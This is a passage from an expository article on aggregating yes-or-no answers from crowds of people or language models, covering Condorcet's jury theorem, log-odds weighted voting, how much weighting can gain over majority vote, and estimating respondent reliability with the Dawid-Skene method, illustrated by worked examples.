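# Majority voting and machine-learned aggregation of yes-or-no answers: how much learned weights improve a crowd's accuracy

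## Background: combining separate answers to yes-or-no questions

Majority voting combines several answers to the same yes-or-no question by choosing the answer that more than half of the respondents gave, counting each respondent equally. Committees, panels of doctors and firms that pay online workers to label data use it, and researchers now apply it to crowds of language models too. The alternative is a *learned aggregator*, a rule whose weights, or whole form, are estimated from data about how respondents answer. Such a rule can give reliable respondents more weight than unreliable ones. Determining how much this improves accuracy over majority voting takes both mathematics and experiments.

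Each question, or *item*, has two possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. Examples are whether a mole is malignant, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether an event will happen before the end of the year. The correct answer must not depend on what the group decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats this condition as the central philosophical commitment of this kind of theory. The condition excludes votes that only express a taste. The respondents, who may be people or models, answer without seeing one another's answers.

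### The table of answers

The raw material is a table. In this invented example five respondents, A to E, have answered six items.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | Majority | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | ? |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes | no | no | ? |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | ? |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | ? |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? |
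| 6 | no | no | yes | no | no | no | ? |

The *answer key* is the last column, or whatever part of it is known. *Redundancy* is the number of answers per item, here five. The *competence* of respondent $j$, written $p_j$, is the probability that $j$ answers an item correctly. Respondent $j$'s answer to item $i$ is $x_{ij}$, which is $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. Majority vote takes the sign of the sum $\sum_j x_{ij}$, and an odd number of respondents avoids ties. A weighted vote takes the sign of $\sum_j w_j x_{ij}$ instead, where $w_j$ is the weight of respondent $j$.

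Suppose the correct answers are yes, no, yes, no, yes, no. The majority was right on every item except 3 and 4. E got all six right, A five, B and D three each, and C only two. Someone who knew these scores beforehand could have given A and E two votes each. This would have corrected item 3, by four votes to three, but item 4 would still have been wrong because A made the same mistake as B, C and D.

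Real tables are usually larger and have many empty cells. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) worked with 39 human datasets. One contains 800 pairs of texts, and the task is to decide whether the second text in each pair follows from the first. Each pair has ten answers from a pool of 164 non-experts, so the average person answered about 49 pairs and about 94% of the cells are empty. Language models make it easy to fill the whole table because every model can answer every item. Singer and colleagues also collected answers to the same pairs from a crowd of models.

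### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, studied how the accuracy of a majority depends on the number of voters. In the modern statement of his theorem, every voter is right with the same probability $p$, and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. For an odd number $n$ of voters, the majority is then right with probability

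$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ respondents are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ that makes a majority. With five respondents of competence 0.7, the chance of exactly three correct answers is 30.9%, of four 36.0% and of five 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. That is 13.7 percentage points better than one respondent, without any learned estimate of who is reliable. With eleven such respondents, the majority is right 92.2% of the time.

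Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that shows where the improvement comes from. Take $n = 2m+1$ voters and add two more. The newcomers can change the outcome only when the existing vote is as close as possible. If the correct side trails by one vote, two correct newcomers rescue it, and if it leads by one, two wrong newcomers sink it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives

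$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}\, p^{m+1}(1-p)^{m+1}(2p-1).$$

Every factor on the right is positive except possibly the last, which has the same sign as $p - 0.5$. When $p$ is above 0.5, accuracy therefore rises with each added pair of voters and approaches 100% as the crowd grows. At exactly 0.5, accuracy stays at 50% however large the crowd is. Below 0.5, accuracy falls as the crowd grows, and five respondents of competence 0.3 produce a correct majority only 16.3% of the time. Respondents who are wrong 70% of the time still provide information, since one could reverse their answers, but a plain majority vote cannot make use of it.

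Shteingart and colleagues also prove that when all respondents are equally competent and the two answers are equally common, no rule beats majority vote. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, relax the requirement that the answers be equally common. If everyone has the same competence $p$, whether the correct answer is yes or no, majority vote matches the best possible rule as long as the share of items whose answer is yes lies between $1-p$ and $p$. At competence 0.7, that range is 30% to 70%. A learned aggregator can therefore beat majority vote only if some of Condorcet's assumptions fail, most obviously because some respondents are better than others.

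If three respondents answer independently, one with competence (probability of being right) 0.9 and two with competence 0.6, their majority is right 79.2% of the time, less often than the strongest respondent alone. When competences are known and errors are independent, the best rule is a weighted vote with log-odds weights, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is a respondent's competence. In this example, that rule always follows the strongest respondent. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises classical results showing that, with independent voters and under mild conditions, majority accuracy tends to 100% as the crowd grows if mean competence exceeds 0.5, although adding much weaker voters can lower it at first.

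A majority vote can be more accurate than the best individual. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, cite studies of skin and breast cancer diagnosis in which the majority view of independent doctors was more accurate than the best doctor. They still recommend weighting opinions by reliability in many cases, but ask how to assess that reliability.

### Separate answers can share their errors

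People who have never spoken to each other can still make correlated errors. Two doctors who have never met can misread the same blurred scan, and two forecasters can trust the same bad poll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared surroundings such as noise or heat. A secret ballot does not remove these influences. Language models also seem to make correlated errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that models of similar overall accuracy tend to do well and badly on the same questions.

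Most aggregators assume *conditional independence*, meaning that once the correct answer is known, one respondent's answer gives no further information about another's. Answers can still be correlated under this assumption, since competent respondents each tend to answer correctly and so often agree. The assumption fails when a question misleads everyone at once.

Misleading items can make a majority less accurate even when average competence stays the same. Suppose five items in six are straightforward and one is misleading, and every respondent has competence 0.8 on the straightforward items and 0.2 on the misleading ones. Average competence is still 0.7. But if A is wrong, the item is more likely to be misleading, so the chance that B is also wrong rises from 30% to 47%. A majority of five is then right 79.5% of the time, compared with 83.7% for five independent respondents with competence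 0.7. Adding respondents can raise accuracy only to 83.3%, still slightly below the figure for five independent respondents, because a very large crowd gets every straightforward item right and every misleading item wrong.

One could try to restore independence by conditioning on the misleading evidence as well as on the correct answer. The encyclopedia's entry explains that Condorcet's conclusion still wouldn't follow, because respondents are not better than chance under all circumstances once the misleading ones are included. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independent opinion. Which one applies depends on such things as the evidence people share, so saying only that respondents "answered independently" establishes very little.

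### Three kinds of learned aggregator

Learned aggregators differ mainly in where the information about reliability comes from.

Some methods use only the responses, without an answer key. Dawid and Skene proposed the earliest of these in 1979. In outline, a computer starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's, scores each respondent against them, recomputes the answers with those scores as weights, and repeats until the results settle. The first scores can be misleading. In the table above, E was right on all six items and C on only two, but each agreed with the majority on four, so a first round of scoring against the majority would rate the best and worst respondents equally. Six items are far too few for such a method. With more data, the pattern of agreements can separate good respondents from bad ones, provided their errors are close enough to independent.

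Others score respondents on items with known answers, such as test questions mixed in among the rest or, in forecasting, past questions whose outcomes are known. They can then estimate each respondent's reliability by counting their right and wrong answers. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses the same weighting formula for this approach and for Dawid and Skene's method. The only difference is whether the reliabilities come from counts against the known answers or from the iterative procedure.

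A more recent approach is to train a general function on other crowds and apply it unchanged to a new one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Foundation Model for Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, trained a neural network called CrowdFM on a large collection of simulated crowds with varied behaviour. The network takes the full record of who answered what and returns an answer to each question. Training requires the correct answers, which are known because the crowds are simulated. With any such function, it is uncertain how closely the training crowds resemble the real one.

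Many practitioners use none of these methods. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol for labelling texts with eleven language models, uses plain majority vote because it is easy to interpret and requires no training data or tuning. It also cites earlier studies in which majority vote outperformed Dawid and Skene's method with ten to twenty fairly good annotators. But Liu and colleagues report that, on 22 real benchmarks, CrowdFM matched or surpassed methods fitted separately to each dataset. Such results depend a good deal on how one measures the difference.

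### Measuring the gain

The *gain over majority* is the aggregator's accuracy minus that of majority vote on the same responses, in percentage points. Another measure is the share of the majority's errors that the aggregator removes, which is $(a-m)/(1-m)$, where $m$ is the accuracy of majority vote and $a$ is the accuracy of the aggregator. A two-point gain from 84% to 86% removes one error in eight, while a two-point gain from 96% to 98% removes half of them. The gain in points better shows how many more items are answered correctly, but the share of errors removed is fairer to an aggregator that had little room to improve.

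Small gains are hard to establish. Wang gives the example of a test with 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. The questions are a sample of all possible questions, and a score of 50 would typically change by about five on another equally good set of 100, so a difference of two is very little evidence that the second model is better.

Comparing the two rules item by item is more sensitive, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons where practical. Items on which the rules agree don't affect the difference in accuracy. When the rules disagree on a yes-or-no item, one is right and the other is wrong, so the gain is the number of items only the aggregator gets right, minus the number only majority voting gets right, divided by the total number of items. The gain therefore can't exceed the share of items on which the rules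 disagree, which anyone can calculate without an answer key.

The sign test treats each disagreement between two equally good rules as a fair coin toss. Suppose an aggregator gains two points on a hundred items. If it rescued two items and spoiled none, both disagreements would favour it by luck one time in four. If it rescued four and spoiled two, luck alone would produce a result at least that favourable about 34% of the time. A one-point gain from a single rescue would occur by luck half the time. Reaching the conventional 5% threshold, with a test that allows for either rule being better, takes at least six rescues with none spoiled, a gain of six points on a hundred items. If the aggregator rescued 4% of items and spoiled 2%, its two-point gain would need about 580 items to reach that threshold.

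Published error bars can make small gains look more certain than they are. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies and checked how often the usual intervals, which assume a bell-shaped distribution, contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often. The sign test avoids this problem when it is calculated exactly.

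A significance test does not correct for an unfair comparison, though. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) compares majority vote with CrowdTruth, a method that scores each candidate label and accepts those above a cutoff. CrowdTruth was more accurate on all four tasks, and the differences were significant under McNemar's test, which also uses only the cases where the two methods disagree. But the detailed scores for CrowdTruth use the cutoff that worked best on each task, judged against the answer key. Majority vote was not tuned this way, so part of the measured gain may come from choosing the cutoff after seeing the answers.

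## The largest gain that weighting respondents can give

An aggregator that has to estimate competences from data can do no better, on average, than one that already knows them, so the gain from weighting with known competences is an upper limit on the gain from learned weights. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out the best rule for groups such as a firm's management, whose members share a goal but differ in their ability to judge how to achieve it. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, present the same result. Shapley had proved it in 1979 and only later learned that people working on pattern recognition and automata had found it earlier.

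### From Bayes' theorem to the log-odds rule

Take a single item and write $x_j$ for respondent $j$'s answer, again $+1$ or $-1$. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the correct answer is yes, given all the answers, are

$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(\text{no}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}\times\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid \text{yes})}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid \text{no})}.$$

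If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the first fraction on the right is 1. If errors are independent, the second fraction splits into a product with one factor per respondent. If respondent $j$ is just as accurate when the correct answer is yes as when it is no, that factor is $p_j/(1-p_j)$ after a yes and $(1-p_j)/p_j$ after a no. Someone who knows $p_j$ can calculate it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

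$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(\text{no}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j\,\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}.$$

The log-odds rule answers yes when the sum is positive and no when it is negative. It therefore picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes, so no rule of any form can be right more often. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) make this point about crowds of language models in *Beyond Majority Voting*.

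A respondent of competence 0.6 gets a weight of 0.41, one of competence 0.8 gets 1.39 and one of competence 0.9 gets 2.20, so one respondent of competence 0.9 outweighs five of competence 0.6. A respondent's weight depends only on their own competence, so it stays the same in every group, which Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) find counterintuitive in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*. The respondent's influence still varies between groups, since a weight of 2.20 can decide everything in one group and very little in another.

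The derivation assumes independent errors, known competences, equal accuracy on yes items and no items, and even prior odds. The last assumption is the easiest to drop. If only one item in five has the answer yes, the sum gains a constant term of $\ln(1/4)=-1.39$, which has the same effect as an extra no from a respondent of competence 0.8. The other weights do not change. Respondents who are better on one kind of item than on the other need two weights each. For questions about which of two texts is better, Ai and colleagues avoid both complications by randomizing the order of the texts, assuming that the order does not affect a model's choice. Independence is much harder to ensure, and competences usually have to be estimated.

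### When weights change the verdict

When everyone is equally competent and better than chance, all the weights are the same, so no rule beats majority vote. Ai and colleagues apply this to repeated samples from one language model, where weighting some samples more than others gains nothing.

Equal competence is sufficient for majority vote to be the best rule, but not necessary. If there are $2s+1$ respondents and none has a competence below 0.5, majority vote is best exactly when the $s+1$ smallest weights add up to at least as much as the $s$ largest, because then no minority can outweigh a majority. Five respondents with competences 0.75, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.65 meet this condition, since the two best have a combined weight of 2.04 and the other three 2.22. Weighting their answers therefore cannot improve on majority vote, even if their competences are known exactly.

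Shapley and Grofman give an example with three people. With competences 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best rule is to follow the third person, who is right 70% of the time against 67.3% for the majority. If the first person's competence rises to 0.65, majority vote becomes the best rule, with an accuracy of 71.9%. The weights change smoothly with competence, but three people can form only a few coalitions, so the best rule changes only when one coalition's total weight overtakes that of its opponents.

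The gain therefore comes entirely from splits in which a minority outweighs the majority. If $S$ is the set of those splits, $f_s$ is how often split $s$ occurs and $q_s$ is the probability that the minority is right when it does, then

$$\text{gain}=\sum_{s\in S} f_s\,(2q_s-1).$$

The factor $2q_s-1$ appears because each reversal corrects a wrong answer with probability $q_s$ and replaces a right answer with a wrong one with probability $1-q_s$. A reversal at $q_s=0.55$ therefore adds only 0.1 correct answers on average. If the minority's total weight exceeds the majority's by $d$, then $q_s=1/(1+e^{-d})$.

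### Two groups of five

In the first group, one expert has competence 0.9 and four others have 0.6. The majority is right if the expert is right along with at least two of the others, or if the expert is wrong and at least three of the others are right:

$$0.9\times 0.8208+0.1\times 0.4752=0.786.$$

The expert's weight is 2.20 and the other four weights total 1.62, so the log-odds rule always gives the expert's answer and is right 90% of the time. This is 11.4 points better than the majority and removes more than half of the majority's errors.

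The second group has five members, A to E, with competences 0.8, 0.75, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6. Majority vote is right 84.0% of the time. The members' weights are 1.39, 1.10, 0.85, 0.62 and 0.41, which add up to 4.36, so a pair needs more than 2.18 to outweigh the other three. A and B together have 2.48, and A and C have 2.23. No other pair has enough weight, and no single respondent does. The log-odds rule therefore differs from majority vote only when A and B, or A and C, disagree with the other three.

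| Group | Minority that prevails | Share of items | Minority is right | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and four at 0.6 | Expert and one other | 17.3% | 80.0% | 10.4 |
| 0.9 and four at 0.6 | Expert alone | 3.6% | 64.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.8 down to 0.6 | A and B | 3.9% | 64.9% | 1.2 |
| 0.8 down to 0.6 | A and C | 3.7% | 52.8% | 0.2 |

A and B are right while C, D and E are wrong on 2.5% of items, and the reverse happens on 1.4%. A and C are right while the other three are wrong on 2.0% of items, and the reverse happens on 1.8%, so siding with them is hardly better than a coin toss. Altogether, the log-odds rule corrects a wrong majority answer on 4.5% of items and overturns a right one on 3.1%. Its accuracy is 85.4%, 1.4 points higher than that of majority voting.

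The best member of the second group is a third more likely to be right than the worst, yet weighting the members with perfect knowledge of their competence removes only one in twelve of the majority's errors. A gain this small would also be hard to detect, since it would need about 1,600 items to reach the 5% threshold in the sign test of the previous section.

### Crowd size, spread and respondents at chance

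Adding respondents usually shrinks the gain, because majority vote makes fewer errors for weighting to correct. Suppose the expert of competence 0.9 is joined by more and more respondents of competence 0.6. The expert's vote is worth 5.4 of theirs, so the log-odds rule sides with the expert unless the others who disagree with the expert outnumber those who agree by six or more.

| Respondents | Majority vote | Log-odds rule | Gain in points |
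|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.6% | 90.0% | 11.4 |
| 11 | 81.4% | 90.6% | 9.2 |
| 51 | 93.9% | 96.2% | 2.4 |
| 101 | 98.2% | 98.8% | 0.6 |

A single expert matters less in a larger crowd, but the gain also vanishes as a crowd grows with the same mix of competences. If average competence is above 0.5, both rules approach 100% accuracy, which leaves weighting nothing to improve. Grofman and colleagues had already remarked, citing unpublished work, that the best weights seemed to improve little on majority vote in large groups.

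The share of errors that weighting removes, by contrast, keeps growing in large crowds as more respondents are added, unless all competences are equal. *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016) derives the exponential rate at which each rule's error shrinks as the crowd grows, and majority vote has the slower rate whenever competences differ. If half the respondents have competence 0.8 and half 0.6, the rates are 0.092 per respondent for majority vote and 0.122 for the log-odds rule. In a large crowd with this mix, majority vote needs about a third more respondents to match the log-odds rule's accuracy. Where each answer costs money, this difference in crowd size may be a better measure of the value of weighting than the gain in points.

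The gain grows more than proportionally with the spread of competence. The second group of five has an average competence of 0.7, with steps of 0.05 between its members. Doubling the steps, so that the competences are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, raises the gain from 1.4 points to 6.2, with majority vote reaching 85.0% and the log-odds rule 91.2%. It also quadruples the variance of competence, and for competences not far above one half, the difference between the two exponential rates is roughly proportional to that variance. In *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) observe the same dependence on variance in simulated groups of five.

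Adding respondents who guess at random lowers the accuracy of majority vote but not of the log-odds rule, which gives them a weight of zero. For example, the majority of three respondents who are each right 70% of the time is right 78.4% of the time. If two guessers join them, the accuracy of majority vote falls to 72.1%, while that of the log-odds rule stays at 78.4%.

A respondent who is right less often than chance gets a negative weight, so the rule reverses their answer. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) derives an error bound for the log-odds rule in which a respondent of competence 0.3 contributes as much as one of competence 0.7. If the two newcomers have competence 0.3 instead of 0.5, majority vote drops to 58.5%, but the log-odds rule reaches 83.7%, a gain of 25 points and the same accuracy as if all five had competence 0.7. Abramowitz and Mattei doubt that negative weights are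 practical among people, since anyone who knew their weight was negative might start voting the other way. Forbidding negative weights amounts to dropping the two newcomers, which brings accuracy back to 78.4%.

When enough respondents do worse than chance, enlarging the crowd doesn't make majority vote more accurate. In *Beyond Condorcet*, Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues (2011) simulated groups whose competences ranged evenly from 0 to 1, requiring only that a unanimous verdict be right more often than wrong. Majority vote was right about 69% of the time with either five voters or 500. A weighted rule reached 94% in large groups, even though it had to estimate the competences from votes on 100 issues, so the best possible weights must gain at least 25 points over majority vote in these groups. When Baharad and colleagues instead drew competences from 0.1 to 1, raising the average to about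 0.55, majority vote approached 100% as the crowd grew, and the large gain disappeared.

No useful limit on the gain holds for all crowds. If every respondent is right at least half the time, so is the majority vote, and weighting can add at most 50 percentage points. A crowd of one infallible respondent and a great many guessers comes close to that limit. If respondents are moderately competent and their accuracies differ by ten or twenty points, weighting can add at most a few points, and often it can add none.

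### The best respondent or a selected few

Following the single best respondent and taking a majority vote among the best three are both weighted votes, in which the chosen respondents get a weight of one and the rest get zero. When competences are known, the log-odds rule is never less accurate than either. Ai and colleagues show that it is more accurate than the best respondent unless that respondent's weight is at least the sum of all the others'.

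An expert must therefore be highly competent before the other respondents' answers become useless. With four others at a competence of 0.6, the expert needs 0.835. With four others at 0.7, the expert needs 0.967, and with ten others at 0.6, the expert needs 0.983.

Shapley and Grofman's main example shows how weak respondents can help strong ones. Two people have competence 0.9 and three have 0.6. Following one of the best two gives 90.0% accuracy, majority vote gives 87.7%, and the log-odds rule gives 92.7%. In this group, the log-odds rule follows the two experts when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't. According to Grofman and colleagues, this example led Shapley to look for the general theorem.

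The exact weights matter less than the formula suggests. In that group, Shapley and Grofman could replace the log-odds weights with one third for each expert and one ninth for each of the others without changing any verdict. For five respondents of competence at least 0.5, every weighted vote that can be best is equivalent to one of seven rules, ignoring ties. *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence* (Sapir, 1998) reproduces a simulation by Nitzan and Paroush of how often each rule is best when competences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The table shows these frequencies and each rule's accuracy in the two groups worked out above, with weights listed from the most competent respondent to the least.

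| Weights | What the rule amounts to | How often best | 0.9 and four at 0.6 | 0.8 down to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Follow the best respondent | 19.9% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Follow the best unless all others disagree | 10.7% | 89.0% | 83.3% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | Follow the best unless the next three all disagree | 22.9% | 86.4% | 84.7% |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | Majority, but the best prevails with the second or third | 19.4% | 83.8% | 85.4% |
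| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | Majority, but the best two prevail together | 7.4% | 81.2% | 85.2% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | Majority of the best three | 17.5% | 79.2% | 84.5% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Majority of all five | 2.2% | 78.6% | 84.0% |

Majority vote is the best rule in only one group in 45, but it can be nearly as accurate as the best rule. In the second group, six of the seven rules are within about two points of one another, and only following the best respondent does much worse. In the first group, the choice of rule matters a great deal because one respondent is far more accurate than the others.

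The contrast is greater in larger groups. When the log-odds weights follow an exponential distribution, Sapir calculates that with eleven people the expert rule is best about 1% of the time, and majority vote about once in a hundred million. But the rule that is best more often does not always have the higher average accuracy, which matters more when choosing between them. If competences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the best of five respondents has an average competence of 91.7%, and majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With nine respondents the two are level at about 95%, and with eleven majority vote is ahead, 96.6% to 95.8%. Majority vote also does not require knowing who the best respondent is.

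A vote among a selected few lies between these extremes. Berend and Sapir, in *Between the expert and majority rules*, give the exact condition under which such a vote is optimal, which they credit to Gradstein and Nitzan. For the best three of five, the second and third weights together must be at least as large as the first, fourth and fifth combined. The excluded respondents' weights count against the selection because either respondent could have tipped a close vote. Three respondents who are right 80% of the time and two who are right 55% of the time satisfy the condition. Dropping the weaker two raises accuracy from 84.7% to 89.6%, and no other weighting does better.

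Selection helps here because everyone would otherwise count equally. Under the log-odds rule, adding a respondent whose competence is known never lowers accuracy, since the rule gives little weight to a weak one. Selection still matters under that rule when one can afford only $k$ respondents. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that the best $k$ to pay for are the $k$ most accurate if errors are independent and everyone is better than chance. Their proof does not hold when respondents share errors, because the second most accurate respondent may then mostly repeat the first one's answers.

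## Learning reliability from the answers alone

The log-odds rule needs every respondent's competence, but people often collect answers precisely because nobody has an answer key. Agreement between respondents can partly take the key's place. If respondents $j$ and $k$ make independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

$$a_{jk}=p_jp_k+(1-p_j)(1-p_k),\quad\text{which gives}\quad 2a_{jk}-1=(2p_j-1)(2p_k-1).$$

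This formula assumes the *one-coin model*, in which each respondent's competence is the same for every item. Two respondents with competence 0.9 agree on 82% of items, and two with competence 0.6 agree on 52%. A guesser agrees with anyone half the time.

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The values of $2a-1$ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the other one cancels B and C:

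$$(2p_A-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times 0.32}{0.24}=0.64.$$

So $2p_A-1$ is either 0.8 or −0.8. The first value gives A, B and C competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the second gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both sets produce the same agreement rates, so choosing between them requires an outside assumption, such as that respondents are better than chance on the whole.

### Scoring respondents against the majority

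Comparing each voter with the majority is simpler in a larger crowd. In 1983 Grofman and Feld proposed estimating a voter's competence as the share of past decisions on which the voter sided with the majority. Because the majority is sometimes wrong, this method makes voters look more alike in competence than they are.

Abramowitz and Mattei work out this effect for an independent judge who rates experts by how often they agree with the judge. Their five experts have competences 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A judge of competence 0.6 would rate the best expert at only 0.58 and the weakest three at 0.52. With the correct weights, the best expert would decide every item, but the judge's ratings reduce this expert's weight from 2.20 to 0.32, less than the other four weights combined. Accuracy drops only from 90% to 89.8%, because the experts keep their ranking and the best one is outvoted only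 when all four others disagree.

A majority differs from that judge only in that it includes the vote of the person being scored. If five people answer by tossing coins, each agrees with the majority on an average of 69% of items, because each casts the deciding vote whenever the other four split evenly. In a group that small, agreeing with the majority on seven items out of ten is therefore no evidence of skill. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical and epidemiological measurements, consider comparison with the majority useful when there are many observers.

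### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, turned the cycle of scoring and reweighting outlined in the background section into a statistical method. They applied it to patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer may be unavailable. Their general model gives each observer a table of error rates. For yes-or-no items, this is the two-coin model, in which each observer has one accuracy on yes items and another on no items. The one-coin form is easier to follow.

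The method looks for the competences that make the observed table of answers most probable. If yes and no are equally common, the probability of the table, or *likelihood*, is

$$L(p)=\prod_i\left[\tfrac12\prod_{j:\,x_{ij}=1}p_j\prod_{j:\,x_{ij}=-1}(1-p_j)+\tfrac12\prod_{j:\,x_{ij}=1}(1-p_j)\prod_{j:\,x_{ij}=-1}p_j\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is for the case where the correct answer to item $i$ is yes, and the second is for the case where it is no. The products over $j$ include only the respondents who answered item $i$, so the formula still works when some answers are missing.

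No simple formula gives the maximum. With the correct answers, one could find each competence by counting, and with the competences, one could calculate how probable each answer is. *Expectation-maximisation*, or EM, alternates between these two calculations. The expectation step takes the current competences and computes the probability $q_i$ that the answer to item $i$ is yes:

$$q_i=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\sum_j x_{ij}\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\right)}.$$

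The sum is the one in the log-odds rule, so an item's verdict is yes when $q_i$ exceeds one half. The maximisation step then re-estimates each competence as the expected share of correct answers among the $n_j$ items that respondent $j$ answered:

$$p_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\left[\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}=1}q_i+\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}=-1}(1-q_i)\right].$$

A yes on an item with $q_i=0.8$ thus counts as 0.8 of a correct answer, and a no as 0.2. If the share of yes items is unknown, it can be estimated as the average of the $q_i$, and its log-odds are added to the sum as a constant.

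The algorithm usually starts from the majority vote, which sets each $q_i$ to 1 or 0, and then repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. No round can lower the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". But it may stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest one. If every competence starts at exactly 0.5, the estimates never change, because every $q_i$ is then one half and so is every new competence.

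*Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) replaces the probabilities with definite verdicts after every expectation step. In the paper's tests, this "hard" version converged up to about eight times faster, with similar accuracy. But it treats a verdict with 51% probability the same as one with 99%, which can matter a lot in small tables.

### A ten-item example

Suppose five respondents, A to E, answer ten items. On each of the first nine, exactly one respondent disagrees with the other four. C, D and E are each the lone dissenter three times. On item ten, A and B say yes and the other three say no, so the majority answer is no. A and B therefore agree with the majority on nine items, and C, D and E on seven each.

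Nine agreements out of ten give a raw competence estimate of 0.9. Add-one smoothing, which adds one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement to each record, gives a safer estimate. A and B then have an estimated competence of 10/12, or odds of 5 to 1, and the others have 8/12, or odds of 2 to 1. On item ten, yes has a total weight of $2\ln 5=3.22$ and no has $3\ln 2=2.08$, so the verdict changes to yes. The other nine verdicts do not change.

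The second round scores everyone against the new verdicts. A and B now agree with all ten, while C, D and E each agree with one fewer than before.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements of A and B | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreements of C, D and E | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Weight of A and B, each | ln 5 = 1.61 | ln 11 = 2.40 |
| Weight of C, D and E, each | ln 2 = 0.69 | ln 1.4 = 0.34 |
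| Total for yes on item ten | 3.22 | 4.80 |
| Total for no on item ten | 2.08 | 1.01 |
| Probability of yes on item ten | 76% | 98% |

The new verdict has strengthened the weights that produced it, and the probability of yes has risen from 76% to 98% with no new answers. A third round changes nothing. If probabilities replace definite verdicts, the probability of yes still rises, but more slowly, reaching 94% in the second round and settling at about 97%.

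Some of that rise is legitimate, because in the first round A and B lost credit for disagreeing with a verdict that was probably wrong. But the second round also counts item ten as evidence for its own answer. Scoring everyone on only the first nine items gives weights of ln 10 and ln 1.75, and a probability of 95%. One item can affect the weights this much because the table has only ten, and it would hardly matter in a table of a thousand.

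Without smoothing, A and B would have an estimated competence of 1 after the second round, and therefore infinite weight. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) observe in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that EM often produces estimates of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's original paper. They consider such values implausible, and their software starts from a weak prior equivalent to about eight imaginary answers, 60% of them correct.

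### Iterative weighted majority voting

*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) avoids infinite weights by using a weighting formula without logarithms. The method starts with the majority's verdicts and estimates each respondent $j$'s competence $\hat p_j$ as the share of items on which $j$ agrees with them. It then gives $j$ the weight $2\hat p_j-1$, takes a new weighted vote, and repeats these steps with the new verdicts. Each round assigns every item a definite verdict rather than a probability.

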